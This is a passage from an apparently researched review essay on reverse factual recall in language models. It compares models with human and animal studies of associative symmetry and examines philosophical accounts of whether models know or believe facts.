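$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.25 \approx 0.78.$$

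A reverse question allows four lookups. If the one from the right band fails, the model can still rule out any other band whose bassist it knows. With three wrong options and a 70% chance of eliminating each, its average chance of guessing correctly is about 63%, so it scores

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.63 \approx 0.89.$$

Real answer options are less convenient, since a model may know nothing about the bassist of Set the Tone. But a model with no backward link could still get equal or better scores on reverse multiple-choice questions.

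Lin and colleagues' models did well on multiple-choice questions only when the name had come first in training, which favors forward lookup. But those models were smaller and had learned invented facts through fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to GPT-5.

Two tests could settle whether newer models answer reverse multiple-choice questions by forward lookup. If they do, their success on each question should depend on whether they can recall that fact forwards, and much less on whether they can recall it in reverse. The second test would be to edit an open model so that Love and Money leads to a different bassist, then repeat the question about Paterson. A model that uses forward lookup should stop choosing Love and Money, while one with a separate link from Paterson to the band should keep choosing it, because such edits hardly affect the reverse direction.

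### Answers that a model almost never gives

Other evidence shows that a model can hold information it doesn't produce. Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) found that models hold more factual knowledge internally than they express in their outputs, to varying degrees. Their paper, *Inside-Out*, calls the difference hidden knowledge. In an extreme case, a model perfectly knew an answer by the paper's measure but was very unlikely to give it even once in many attempts.

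However, hidden knowledge doesn't have to be a backward link. A model might recognize Love and Money as the right answer once someone proposes it, for the same reason it does well on multiple-choice questions.

### What thinking adds

With thinking switched on, GPT-5 gained 12 percentage points on forward questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. The gap would have narrowed almost as much if thinking had recovered the same share of failures in both directions, because GPT-5 had more room to improve on reverse questions. Without thinking, it failed on 26% of the encoded facts in reverse questions and 17.1% in forward ones. Thinking recovered about 73% of the reverse failures and 70% of the forward failures.

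Calderon and colleagues give good reasons to regard thinking as an aid to recall. The facts they tested require no chain of reasoning. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall without thinking, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Their answers also became more consistent, so they were not just producing a wider range of guesses. By contrast, asking the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step made them more likely to give at least one correct answer out of eight, but less reliable overall.

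In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined how thinking helps with simple factual questions. Two Gemini 2.5 models and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each question up to 100 times. Thinking raised the chance that at least one attempt was correct, nearly doubling it for Qwen3 on one set of questions. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

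A model may answer reverse questions by generating candidates and checking each one with the forward question, as GPT-4 reportedly did with celebrities and their mothers. Gekhman and colleagues observed that thinking text often lists candidate answers, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it. Their experiments covered factual questions in general, but several results bear on how much of reverse recall this process could explain.

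In one experiment, they replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so part of the benefit came from the extra computation that more tokens allow. The filler contained no candidate answers, so the model can't have been picking them out of its own text. But filler never matched real thinking, and beyond a certain length it made the results worse.

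The content of the thinking text mattered too. The researchers listed the facts a model had mentioned while thinking, then gave it only that list, with thinking switched off. This worked considerably better than filler of a similar length. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the earlier kings. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming and compare it to how one idea brings related ideas to mind in people.

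Priming and candidate checking are hard to tell apart here. Before supplying the list, the researchers removed any statement that answered the question, but they kept other mentions of the same name. Some lists may therefore have included the right candidate, which the model could have confirmed with a forward lookup. The kings of Nepal suggest another explanation, since texts usually list kings in order and the first nine could have prompted the tenth.

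A model that relies on its own text can also be misled by its own mistakes. On the first set of questions, answers were correct 41.4% of the time when the thinking contained only correct facts, and 26.4% of the time when at least one fact was wrong. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably lead to both more wrong facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

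Models may not yet reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that four models trained to reason did better on recall questions when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction that is unnecessary for mathematics or coding. Further training that rewarded correct answers also improved models' access to their stored facts.

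If models answer many reverse questions by generating candidates and checking them, thinking should help most when there are few plausible candidates. A model can check each king of a country, but it can't check everyone who might be the child of a woman who rarely appears in its training data.

### Matching the tests for models and people

Psychologists have tested people and animals in both directions for much longer, with tasks that roughly correspond to the tests for language models:

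| Test for people or animals | Closest test for a language model |
|---|---|
| Show one word of a studied pair and ask for the other | Open questions, forward and reverse, about a fact learned in one order |
| Show an item from a learned list and ask for the next or the previous one | Asking for the next or the previous line of a text |
| Show a picture and offer a choice of others that might go with it | Multiple-choice questions |
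| Measure surprise at a wrong pairing | Comparing the probability of the right name with that of a random one |

These tests can give different results in people as well as in models. In *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, Kahana (2002) cites experiments in which people often failed to recognize a word from a list but later recalled it when they saw its partner. This is a little like the models that could say who composed "Abyssal Melodies" but couldn't pick the composer from four names.

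### Word pairs

Someone who learns the word pair "absence, hollow" might form two links, one in each direction, that can differ in strength, or a single unit that either word brings back. The psychologists Asch and Ebenholtz argued for the single unit in 1962, under the name associative symmetry. In the terms used for language models, the two possibilities are a pair of directed associations and one direction-neutral representation.

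Kahana expressed both ideas with the same kind of matrix memory as in the example of France and Paris. If $a$ and $b$ are the vectors for the two words, a one-way memory adds $b\,a^{\top}$ to its matrix for each pair, and only forward recall works. A symmetric memory adds the two vectors together before storing them:

$$W = (a + b)(a + b)^{\top}.$$

Let $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W a = W b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = a + b.$$

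Either word retrieves the whole pair. This matrix is its own transpose, so it can answer the reverse questions that the one-way memory couldn't.

To find out which model describes people better, Kahana had 15 students study lists of 12 word pairs, with each pair shown for two seconds at a time. After a distracting task, they saw one word of each pair and tried to recall the other. They recalled 56.9% of the words in the forward direction and 56.5% in the backward direction. Many earlier studies had also found little or no difference.

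Equal averages don't settle the question, because a person could recall half the pairs only forwards and the other half only backwards. Kahana therefore tested every pair twice, either in the same direction or in opposite directions, and measured how well one result predicted the other. The measure was Yule's $Q$,

$$Q = \frac{ad - bc}{ad + bc},$$

where $a$ now counts the pairs that a person recalled on both tests, $d$ the pairs recalled on neither, and $b$ and $c$ the pairs recalled on only one of them. $Q$ is 0 if the two results are unrelated and 1 if they agree as closely as possible. It averaged 0.88 for two tests in the same direction and 0.91 for tests in opposite directions. Success in one direction predicted success in the other as well as it predicted success on a repeat of the same test.

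We can roughly estimate $Q$ for GPT-5 from the figures that Calderon and colleagues report. Larger models failed only in reverse on 40% to 50% of the facts they did not know, and in both directions on another 15% to 30%. If those ranges apply to GPT-5, it failed in both directions on 9% or 10% of encoded facts, only in reverse on 16% or 17%, and only forwards on 7% or 8%. That gives a $Q$ of between 0.6 and 0.7, clearly lower than for the students. Without a figure for repeated tests in the same direction, we can't say how much of the difference is due to direction.

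A high $Q$ doesn't prove that a pair is stored as a single unit, either. Aenugu and Huber warn that differences between people and between word pairs can make memory look symmetric when it isn't. Someone with a good memory tends to do well on both tests, and so does anyone given an easy pair. Kahana guarded against this by calculating $Q$ separately for each person and comparing the two kinds of repeat test. But both values are so close to 1 that a difference between them would be hard to detect.

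The students also had advantages that a language model lacks in training. They saw both words at once, could rehearse them in either order, and knew they might have to recall either one. They also took the test soon after studying the list. In these respects, the experiment is more like giving a model a fact in its prompt than training the model on it.

### When people do better forwards

Human recall becomes lopsided when people practice in only one direction. In an older procedure called anticipation learning, people repeatedly see the first word of a pair and have to produce the second. They then usually recall the second word more easily than the first. Asch and Ebenholtz attributed this to the word itself rather than the link between the two, since producing a word repeatedly makes it easier to recall. Language models train in much the same way, producing only the later item.

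Not everyone accepted that explanation. *Associative Asymmetry in S-R vs R-S Recall of Double-Function Lists* describes an experiment in which every word appeared once as a cue and once as an answer, in different pairs, so people had practiced producing all of them. Backward recall was still significantly worse. In another study that Kahana reviews, people practiced pairs they already knew in the forward direction for 15 rounds. Their answers became faster, but when the direction changed, they slowed almost to their original speed.

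Recall is also less symmetric for related words, which are more like facts. Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019, *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*) had people learn 30 related pairs, such as "hunter, forest", and 30 unrelated ones, such as "baker, mountain". They then tested each pair up to eight times, switching direction each time and showing the correct answer after every attempt. Recall of unrelated pairs improved from each test to the next, as if practice in either direction strengthened the same link. Recall of related pairs improved only from one test to the next in the same direction.

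This suggests that people may store related pairs as two separate links. They can form both without much trouble, whereas models trained on one order mostly form only one. The finding also means that symmetry in unrelated word pairs is a poor guide to how people store facts, because facts nearly always connect things by a meaningful relation.

People are clearly better at recalling longer sequences forwards than backwards. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of serial lists*, found an advantage for forward recall in groups of three words as well as in longer lists. When people can recall a list in any order, they are about twice as likely to move from a word to the one after it as to the one before it. GPT-4's recall of *Pride and Prejudice* showed a much larger forward advantage. The comparison is loose, because a sentence from a novel is much longer than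 a word and the people had studied their lists only briefly.

### Surprise in people and monkeys

Some researchers think spontaneous reversal sets humans apart from other animals. A child who learns to think of a dog when she hears "dog" can also say the word when she sees one. Without this ability, language would be hard to use.

van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, compared 55 people with four macaque monkeys in a brain scanner. In the first experiment, 31 people and two monkeys spent three days learning to associate objects with spoken nonsense words. Each pair always appeared in one order. For two of the four pairs the object came first, and for the other two the word did, so that neither order would be surprising in itself.

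In the scanner, 70% of the trials repeated the learned pairs. The rest were split equally among wrong pairs in the usual order, correct pairs in reverse and wrong pairs in reverse. Participants didn't have to answer anything. If they had formed a link that worked backwards, their brains should have responded more strongly to wrong reversed pairs than to correct ones.

Wrong pairs activated a wide network in the human brains, which included language areas but extended well beyond them. The researchers found no significant difference in this effect between the learned order and the reverse. After three days, the monkeys showed no sign of having learned the pairs. After two more weeks and about 960 further presentations of each pair, they reacted to wrong pairs in the learned order, but not in reverse.

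A second experiment used abstract shapes instead of spoken words, and rewards that made the pictures matter to the monkeys. Three monkeys now learned the pairs within three days, but again only in the order they were taught. People again reacted in both directions, though less strongly than with spoken words. They had seen the reversed pairs far less often than the originals, but afterwards rated them almost as familiar.

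The monkeys' results resemble those of GPT-3, which gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when the question was reversed. But showing surprise at a wrong pair is easier than recalling the right one, so a person whose brain reacts to the error might still be unable to name the missing item.

van Kerkoerle and colleagues acknowledge that four monkeys are few and that the people had had a lifetime of words, letters and numbers. An earlier study from the same laboratory partly answers the second point. Infants of four to five months, who can't have learned much from words, also reacted to wrong pairings in both orders.

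### Choosing between pictures

In most behavioral tests, animals that learn an association in one direction do not readily reverse it. In a study that van Kerkoerle and colleagues review, 20 baboons learned two pairs of shapes to more than 80% accuracy. When the order was reversed, they scored 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then learned reversed pairs slightly faster if these matched the original pairs. A chimpanzee called Ai, who learned symbols for numbers, colors and objects, at first needed separate training in each direction. A California sea lion and a beluga whale seem to have reversed associations, perhaps because they had already practiced on many pairs in both directions.

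The evidence from people may be weaker than it looks, because they may have had help that the animals did not. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, report a criticism by Chartier and Fagot, who reviewed 37 studies of people. In nearly all of them, the two items were visible at the same time or the instructions hinted that the pairs worked both ways.

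Navarro and Wasserman removed that help with a task in which reversing a pair leads to mistakes. Participants saw a picture and chose which of two others went with it. An object might go with a certain pattern, while that pattern went with a different object. In some trials, participants saw the pattern and the wrong option was the first object, which a person would choose by reversing the first pair. If people reverse associations spontaneously, they should do worse in these trials, and participants did, scoring 54% compared with 71% in the other trials. When the first picture disappeared a second before the options came up, the scores were 58% and 75%, and 18 of the 20 participants showed the difference. Four pigeons tested on an earlier version of the task did not show this difference.

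The participants kept reversing the pairs even though feedback after every choice gave them reason to stop. But like a multiple-choice question, the task doesn't show that they could have recalled the missing picture without seeing it among the options. A vague sense that two pictures belonged together would have been enough to mislead them.

Navarro and Wasserman describe a theory by Peter Urcuioli that a pigeon may treat the same picture as two different things, depending on whether it appears as the cue or as a possible answer. What the pigeon learns about the picture in one role then doesn't carry over to the other. Wang and Sun proposed a very similar explanation for language models, which may represent Paris differently as a subject and as an answer.

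Some of the remedies for failed reversal are similar in pigeons and language models too. In one experiment, pigeons were more likely to reverse their associations if they had also practiced matching each picture with itself. Ma and colleagues' identity bridge similarly trains a language model on statements like "The name of Bob is Bob". The parallel is limited because this practice doesn't reliably help pigeons when they have to choose between two options, and in at least one other experiment they reversed associations without it.

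## What different accounts of knowledge ask of a model

Experiments show what pigeons, students and GPT-5 can recall. Whether recalling a fact amounts to knowing it depends on what knowledge is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. A model that correctly answers an ordinary forward question may meet one philosopher's standard for knowledge and fail another's.

### Five definitions

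Most of the debate concerns propositional knowledge, or knowing that something is the case, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical definitions of it into conditions for a language model.

The simplest definition is Crispin Sartwell's, on which knowledge is just true belief. The obvious objection is that a lucky guess can be true. Sartwell replies that a guess isn't a belief, because beliefs belong to a coherent system of other beliefs. Fierro and colleagues first define ordinary belief, $Bp$, as high confidence in a statement $p$ compared with its alternatives, for example in Berlin compared with Hamburg. They then define a stronger kind:

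$$B^{+}p \iff Bp \;\wedge\; \forall q\,\bigl[(p \Rightarrow q) \rightarrow Bq\bigr] \;\wedge\; \neg\exists q\,\bigl[Bq \wedge (q \Rightarrow \neg p)\bigr].$$

On one account of knowledge, a model knows $p$ if and only if $p$ is true, the model believes $p$ and everything that follows from it, and the model believes nothing that rules $p$ out.

No person meets this standard, since any statement has infinitely many consequences and nobody has considered most of them. J. L. Austin's account is more practical and avoids this problem. As Fierro and colleagues read him, knowledge is belief that usually leads to correct predictions about relevant matters. In their formal version, the model must have a high probability, such as 95%, of also believing a relevant consequence, though someone still has to decide which consequences are relevant.

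A much older idea, going back at least to Plato, is that knowledge is justified true belief. (Fierro and colleagues credit it to Robert Nozick, who is better known for arguing that someone who knows something would not believe it if it were false.) A model's justification might be a correct chain of reasoning, or a training text that clearly states the fact. In 1963, Edmund Gettier raised what is still the standard objection. Suppose someone sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is out of sight. The person has a reason for the belief, but it is true only by luck.

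Linda Zagzebski tries to exclude such luck. On her account, a knower aims at the truth and reaches it because of that aim, through what she calls intellectual virtue. It is unclear what this means for a language model. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking for a difference between the mechanisms a model uses to recall a fact and those it uses to guess. They mention one partial attempt, in which researchers discarded any fact that a model still got right when critical parts of the question were missing.

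Timothy Williamson takes knowledge as basic and explains belief as an attempt at knowing, instead of explaining knowledge as belief plus something else. Fierro and colleagues translate this into the condition that the model has $p$ in its "knowledge bank". If the bank contains whatever the model says, the model counts as knowing every false thing it says. If the bank is a separate component, nobody had found one when they wrote. The translation seems unfair to Williamson, because knowledge could be basic without having its own component.

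To show how the definitions differ, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Because these answers are contradictory, the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals on Sartwell's definition. It did know this on the justified-belief definition, because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation, and on Austin's, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. Sartwell's definition seems harsh here, since many people would say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a rule with exceptions, and still know what a platypus is.

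Research on factual recall usually sets a lower standard than any of these. The common fill-in-the-blank test checks $Bp$ and the truth of $p$, but not whether the model believes the consequences of $p$ or has any justification for believing $p$. Fierro and colleagues point out that studies of editing are slightly inconsistent, because these studies often judge what a model knew before the edit from a single completion, but judge whether the edit worked from rewordings.

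### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 volunteers, recruited mainly through academic mailing lists. About 53 were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists. The volunteers read an invented story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements about what it takes to know this. On the five-point scale, 1 or 2 counts as disagreement and 4 or 5 as agreement.

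| Knowledge is… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| True belief reached through intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions (Austin) | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |
| Basic, with no further analysis (Williamson) | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |

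The statements simplified the definitions. The statement of Sartwell's definition left out the condition about consequences, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" made people less willing to accept Austin's.

Of the philosophers, 11% thought that language models had knowledge at the time and 54% thought they did not. The computer scientists split almost evenly, 34% to 31%. More people in both groups thought that language models could have knowledge in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. Few thought that only humans could have knowledge (22% and 7%, respectively), so most of the doubt was about language models in particular.

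The survey is a poor guide to current opinion, because eleven percent of 53 philosophers is about six people and models have improved a great deal since 2024. Still, the definition that philosophers liked best is the hardest to test in a model, and the tests that researchers use are closest to definitions that many philosophers reject.

### Belief as a way of predicting behavior

All these definitions except Williamson's include belief, and "high confidence" is a thin account of belief. In one long tradition, philosophers look for belief in behavior. Under Daniel Dennett's interpretationism, a system has beliefs if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett calls such a system "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *AI Wellbeing*).

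If we assume that a chatbot believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, we can predict that it will name the city when asked, correct a user who puts the tower in Rome, and suggest flying to Paris to see it. If these predictions generally hold, an interpretationist will say that the chatbot has the belief. One correct forward answer is weak evidence, because a much simpler hypothesis would predict that answer too.

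A common objection to interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs too easily. We could say that a thermometer believes it is 20 degrees and predict its reading perfectly. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett replies that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does, and attributing beliefs to a thermometer adds nothing to those explanations.

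This reply gives a usable test for language models, where the rival hypothesis is that the model links certain words. That hypothesis better predicted the behavior of the models that had learned about Andoria from plain statements, since these models hardly distinguished a sentence from its negation. An interpretationist therefore needn't say that they believed anything about Andoria, even though they answered simple questions perfectly.

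Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a more favorable case, in which a language model controls a character in a simulated town. The character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. This behavior is hard to explain without mentioning the party. But the character's beliefs were sentences in a text file that the program fed back to the model, so the case is better evidence about facts in the context than about facts in the weights.

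### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act and react like an extravert, whatever their brain is doing to cause this. Likewise, to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. He had set out the view at length in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), building on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

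The dispositions are behavioral, cognitive, or phenomenal (tendencies to have certain conscious experiences). Someone who believes that the pills are in the second drawer has behavioral dispositions to say so if asked and to open that drawer when they need a pill. They also have a cognitive disposition to conclude that the pills are in the same room as the drawer, and a phenomenal disposition to feel surprised if the drawer is empty.

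Nobody can currently determine whether an AI system has conscious experiences, and Schwitzgebel expects the question to stay open for a long time. He therefore proposes a second term, belief*, for the pattern without the experiences. On his account, a language model that has the belief* that $P$ must, among other conditions, consistently output $P$ or something equivalent when asked directly, and frequently do so when $P$ bears on some other question.

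Robust forward recall satisfies the condition about direct questions. The condition about other questions is harder to meet, because models that recall single facts well often fail to combine them unless they write out the steps. Schwitzgebel allows for such mixed cases. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), he discusses people who sincerely affirm that all races are intellectually equal but often act as though they thought otherwise, and he regards them as in between believing and not believing it. A model that can name a country's capital but can't use the fact in a longer question might be in a similar state.

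Critics call this approach unscientific because it leaves out the mental machinery that produces beliefs. Schwitzgebel answers that defining belief by human machinery would give us a science of human belief only. Suppose Trina believes something, and Jordan acts, thinks and feels exactly as she does but has different internal machinery. If we said that Jordan merely "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a word for what the two have in common, and that word would be more useful.

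This is persuasive for someone who shares the whole pattern. It is less helpful for language models, because researchers have tested only a small part of the pattern and want to know what the model would do elsewhere. Block's imaginary machine would correctly answer every question in its giant table. Researchers can use information about the mechanism to judge whether to expect correct answers to untested questions too, even if the mechanism is not part of what belief is.

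Philosophers also disagree about whether an account of belief should include conscious experience. Schwitzgebel includes it because we care about what people inwardly think and feel as well as what they do, but he says he has no strong objection to a purely behavioral version. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that if intelligent aliens visited us, we could know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

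### The case for going "whole hog"

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that systems like ChatGPT have knowledge, beliefs, desires, intentions and understanding in the full sense. They think philosophers go wrong by starting either from a theory of the mind or from the low-level details of the computation. They use the term "Just an X" fallacy for arguing from those details that a system can't know anything because it is "just" predicting the next word.

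Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary descriptions of what the system does, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They then apply general connections between mental capacities: answering a question implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. On this approach, ordinary forward recall is already good evidence of knowledge. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they also argue that people make sense of chatbots by attributing rich mental states to them, and that this works so reliably that philosophers should hesitate to distrust it.

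In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) rightly argue that it is a fallacy to conclude that a model doesn't track the truth because it was trained to predict text. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored humans for leaving more descendants, not for believing truths, but tracking the truth turned out to be a good way to survive. Predicting text could likewise lead a model to track the truth.

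The link from answering to knowing is more doubtful. A quiz contestant who guesses correctly has answered the question without knowing the answer. If "answering" excludes guesses, we first have to establish that the model does it. Cappelen and Dever argue that their descriptions are not loose talk or metaphor, and that errors such as made-up facts don't count against a model's being a thinker, since people make errors too. That is a fair reply to someone who denies that models ever know anything, but it doesn't settle whether a particular answer expresses knowledge.

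The "Just an X" fallacy does not cover every appeal to mechanism. "It only predicts words, so it can't know" is a bad argument about all language models. But if researchers show that a particular answer came from a link between two words, and that the model gives the same answer when the sentence means the opposite, they have specific evidence about that answer. Cappelen and Dever call their approach evidential, so they should be able to accept such evidence even if they would not begin with it.

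### Tacit knowledge

On other accounts, whether a system knows something depends partly on the mechanism behind its behavior. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed one such account in 1990. He said a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody wrote the rule into it but the rule describes an internal structure that guides its behavior. This falls between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A traditional database has explicit knowledge because it looks up a stored sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France". A system merely conforms to a rule if its behavior fits the rule, whatever the cause. For example, the behavior of a program that tells cats from dogs might fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well.

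He set three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Causal systematicity: where a group of inputs and outputs share a pattern in their meanings, one internal mechanism is responsible for all of them.
- Syntactic structure: the internal states for those inputs share some property that engages the mechanism.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses prompts about tourist attractions to illustrate tacit knowledge. "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of" have the same answer for the same reason. In a causally systematic network, one mechanism produces "Paris" for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and another produces "Berlin" for every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorized each prompt separately could give the same answers,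 but it would not have tacit knowledge.

W. V. Quine had challenged the idea of tacit knowledge by asking what makes one set of rules the right one when several fit someone's behavior equally well and the person can't state any of them. Davies's conditions allow an answer, because researchers can intervene on the model. Changing a shared mechanism should change the answers to all the Eiffel Tower prompts and no others, while changing one memorized pair should affect only that prompt.

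Davies himself thought that neural networks with distributed representations failed the condition of syntactic structure. The internal activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from its activity in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no identical property. Budding replies that identical properties aren't necessary. Placing inputs with similar meanings close together in the network's vector space can be enough to send them through the same mechanism.

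Budding attributes this role to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the embedding layer gives a token the same starting vector regardless of the words around it. But the later layers that assemble a representation of the subject could fill the role.

Budding's evidence for causal systematicity is that ROME's edits carried over to most rewordings and left most facts about other subjects unchanged. We would expect this if ROME had altered a shared mechanism. She concludes that there is preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in at least some language models.

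Budding acknowledges that the scores fell short of 100% and that a network may use the same neurons for many facts, so its mechanisms may not be neatly separate. Hase and colleagues' results also suggest that causal tracing doesn't reliably find the mechanism, which may be spread over several layers. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge should be called knowledge. Someone can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it, and we can use a belief in many more situations than a rule of that kind.

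ROME's results are weaker evidence than they appear because its edits may override a fact instead of rewriting it. Budding doesn't discuss this possibility. If an edit overrides the fact, the new answer would carry over to rewordings as long as they all activate the same representation of the Eiffel Tower, even if the old answers had several separate causes. Edits also tend to damage other facts about the same subject, which suggests that any shared mechanism is tied to the Eiffel Tower as a whole and not just to the fact that it is in Paris.

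Disabling the original mechanism is a better test than adding a new one. Elhelo and colleagues came close to this when they removed the components for one question format, which mostly left the same fact intact in other formats. Davies defined causal systematicity relative to a pattern, so both findings could be right. A model might have one mechanism for all rewordings of an open question and another for true-or-false statements.

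An ordinary directed association could therefore meet Davies's conditions, but separate string associations for each wording could not, no matter how many questions the model answered correctly.

### An internal marker of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model for a different reason. They argue that the usual ways of measuring belief from the outside don't work on a language model, though they accept that on many accounts belief requires no particular internal state.

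One such method pays people for accurate forecasts. Suppose you announce a probability $x$ that it will rain, and receive $1 - (1 - x)^2$ dollars if it does and $1 - x^2$ dollars if it doesn't. If you think the chance is 70%, announcing 0.7 gives you an expected 79 cents, while announcing 1 gives you 70 cents. Your expected payment is always highest when you announce the probability you believe. But a model can't receive the money, and we don't know that it would want it. Herrmann and Levinstein add that language models don't plan or act in the world, which is no longer true of models that work as agents. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and change everything inside a model, which they can't do with a person.

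One proposal is to look for an internal marker that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and that the model uses to produce its output. Such a marker counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements. Accuracy means it is mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Coherence means it is logically consistent and doesn't change with the wording. Uniformity means it works the same way across subjects, from geography to arithmetic. Use means it guides the output.

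A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, can tell true sentences from false ones without detecting what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes like those trained in an earlier study to make this distinction. They found that on common facts the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had picked up something that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences.

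Coherence isn't enough either, because a marker for what most Westerners believe could be about as consistent as a marker for truth. Researchers therefore have to apply the requirements together, but they can check accuracy only on settled questions, where truth and common opinion nearly always agree.

By this standard, ordinary forward recall is little evidence that a model knows a fact. A model can complete "The capital of France is" by retrieving an associated word, without classifying any sentence as true. Even a model that has a marker of truth might use it mainly to judge other people's statements. Storing a fact and assessing a claim could be separate abilities, and most recall experiments test only storage.

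### Links between representations

Beckmann and Queloz write about understanding instead of knowledge, but part of their account closely fits the recall of facts. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest, a model has a single internal pattern for a thing, however it is described, like the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. At the next level, which they call state-of-the-world understanding, it has learned how the things these patterns represent are connected. At the highest, it has found a compact rule behind many separate facts.

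The connections that matter for factual recall are at the middle level. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge activates "in San Francisco", "opened in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss", all through one weight matrix. A model can also represent that the bridge is not in Los Angeles by lowering the activity of "Los Angeles". So a correct forward answer expresses this kind of understanding if it came from a directed association rather than a string association.

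A skeptic can object that finding such a pattern doesn't show that the model represents anything, because any good predictor will contain patterns that correlate with things in the world. An expert could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, but nobody would say that the climate model understands them.

Beckmann and Queloz reply with experiments on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Simple linear classifiers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity with almost perfect accuracy. When researchers altered the model's internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. The model was evidently using the record, because altering something merely correlated with the board state would not have changed its moves in this way.

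This is a strong reply about representation in general, but it doesn't transfer directly to stored facts. Othello-GPT works out the board from the moves in its context, whereas a model that names Tom Cruise's mother has to retrieve her name from its weights. Othello-GPT also seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simple rules of thumb were enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a warning that a model that can use a proper representation may still take a shortcut.

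### From concepts to propositions

A link between two patterns is still not a complete thought. If the patterns for Greg and Italy are both active, the model might be representing that Greg lives in Italy, that he has left, or that he wants to go there. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) therefore wants researchers to look for propositional attitudes. These combine a proposition, such as "Greg lives in Italy", with an attitude to it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true.

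Chalmers distinguishes dispositional beliefs from occurrent ones. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and this dispositional belief corresponds to something in a network's weights. An occurrent belief is a judgment someone is making at this moment, and it corresponds to the network's current activity. When a model encodes a fact but doesn't recall it, this looks rather like a dispositional belief that fails to become occurrent. We can't tell from this distinction how often a belief may fail to become occurrent before we should stop calling it a belief.

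Most theories of what an internal state represents rely on one or both of two principles. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. On the use principle, it represents whatever the system uses it to deal with. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine several such theories and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each.

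Chalmers uses the two principles to assess current methods. Causal tracing relies almost entirely on use, since researchers use it to find states that restore the right answer. It handles only one fact at a time, which they must choose in advance. Its results also depend on wording, since "cheese" and the French "fromage" seem to go through quite separate processes. Probes rely on information instead, so researchers need interventions to show that the model uses what the probes find.

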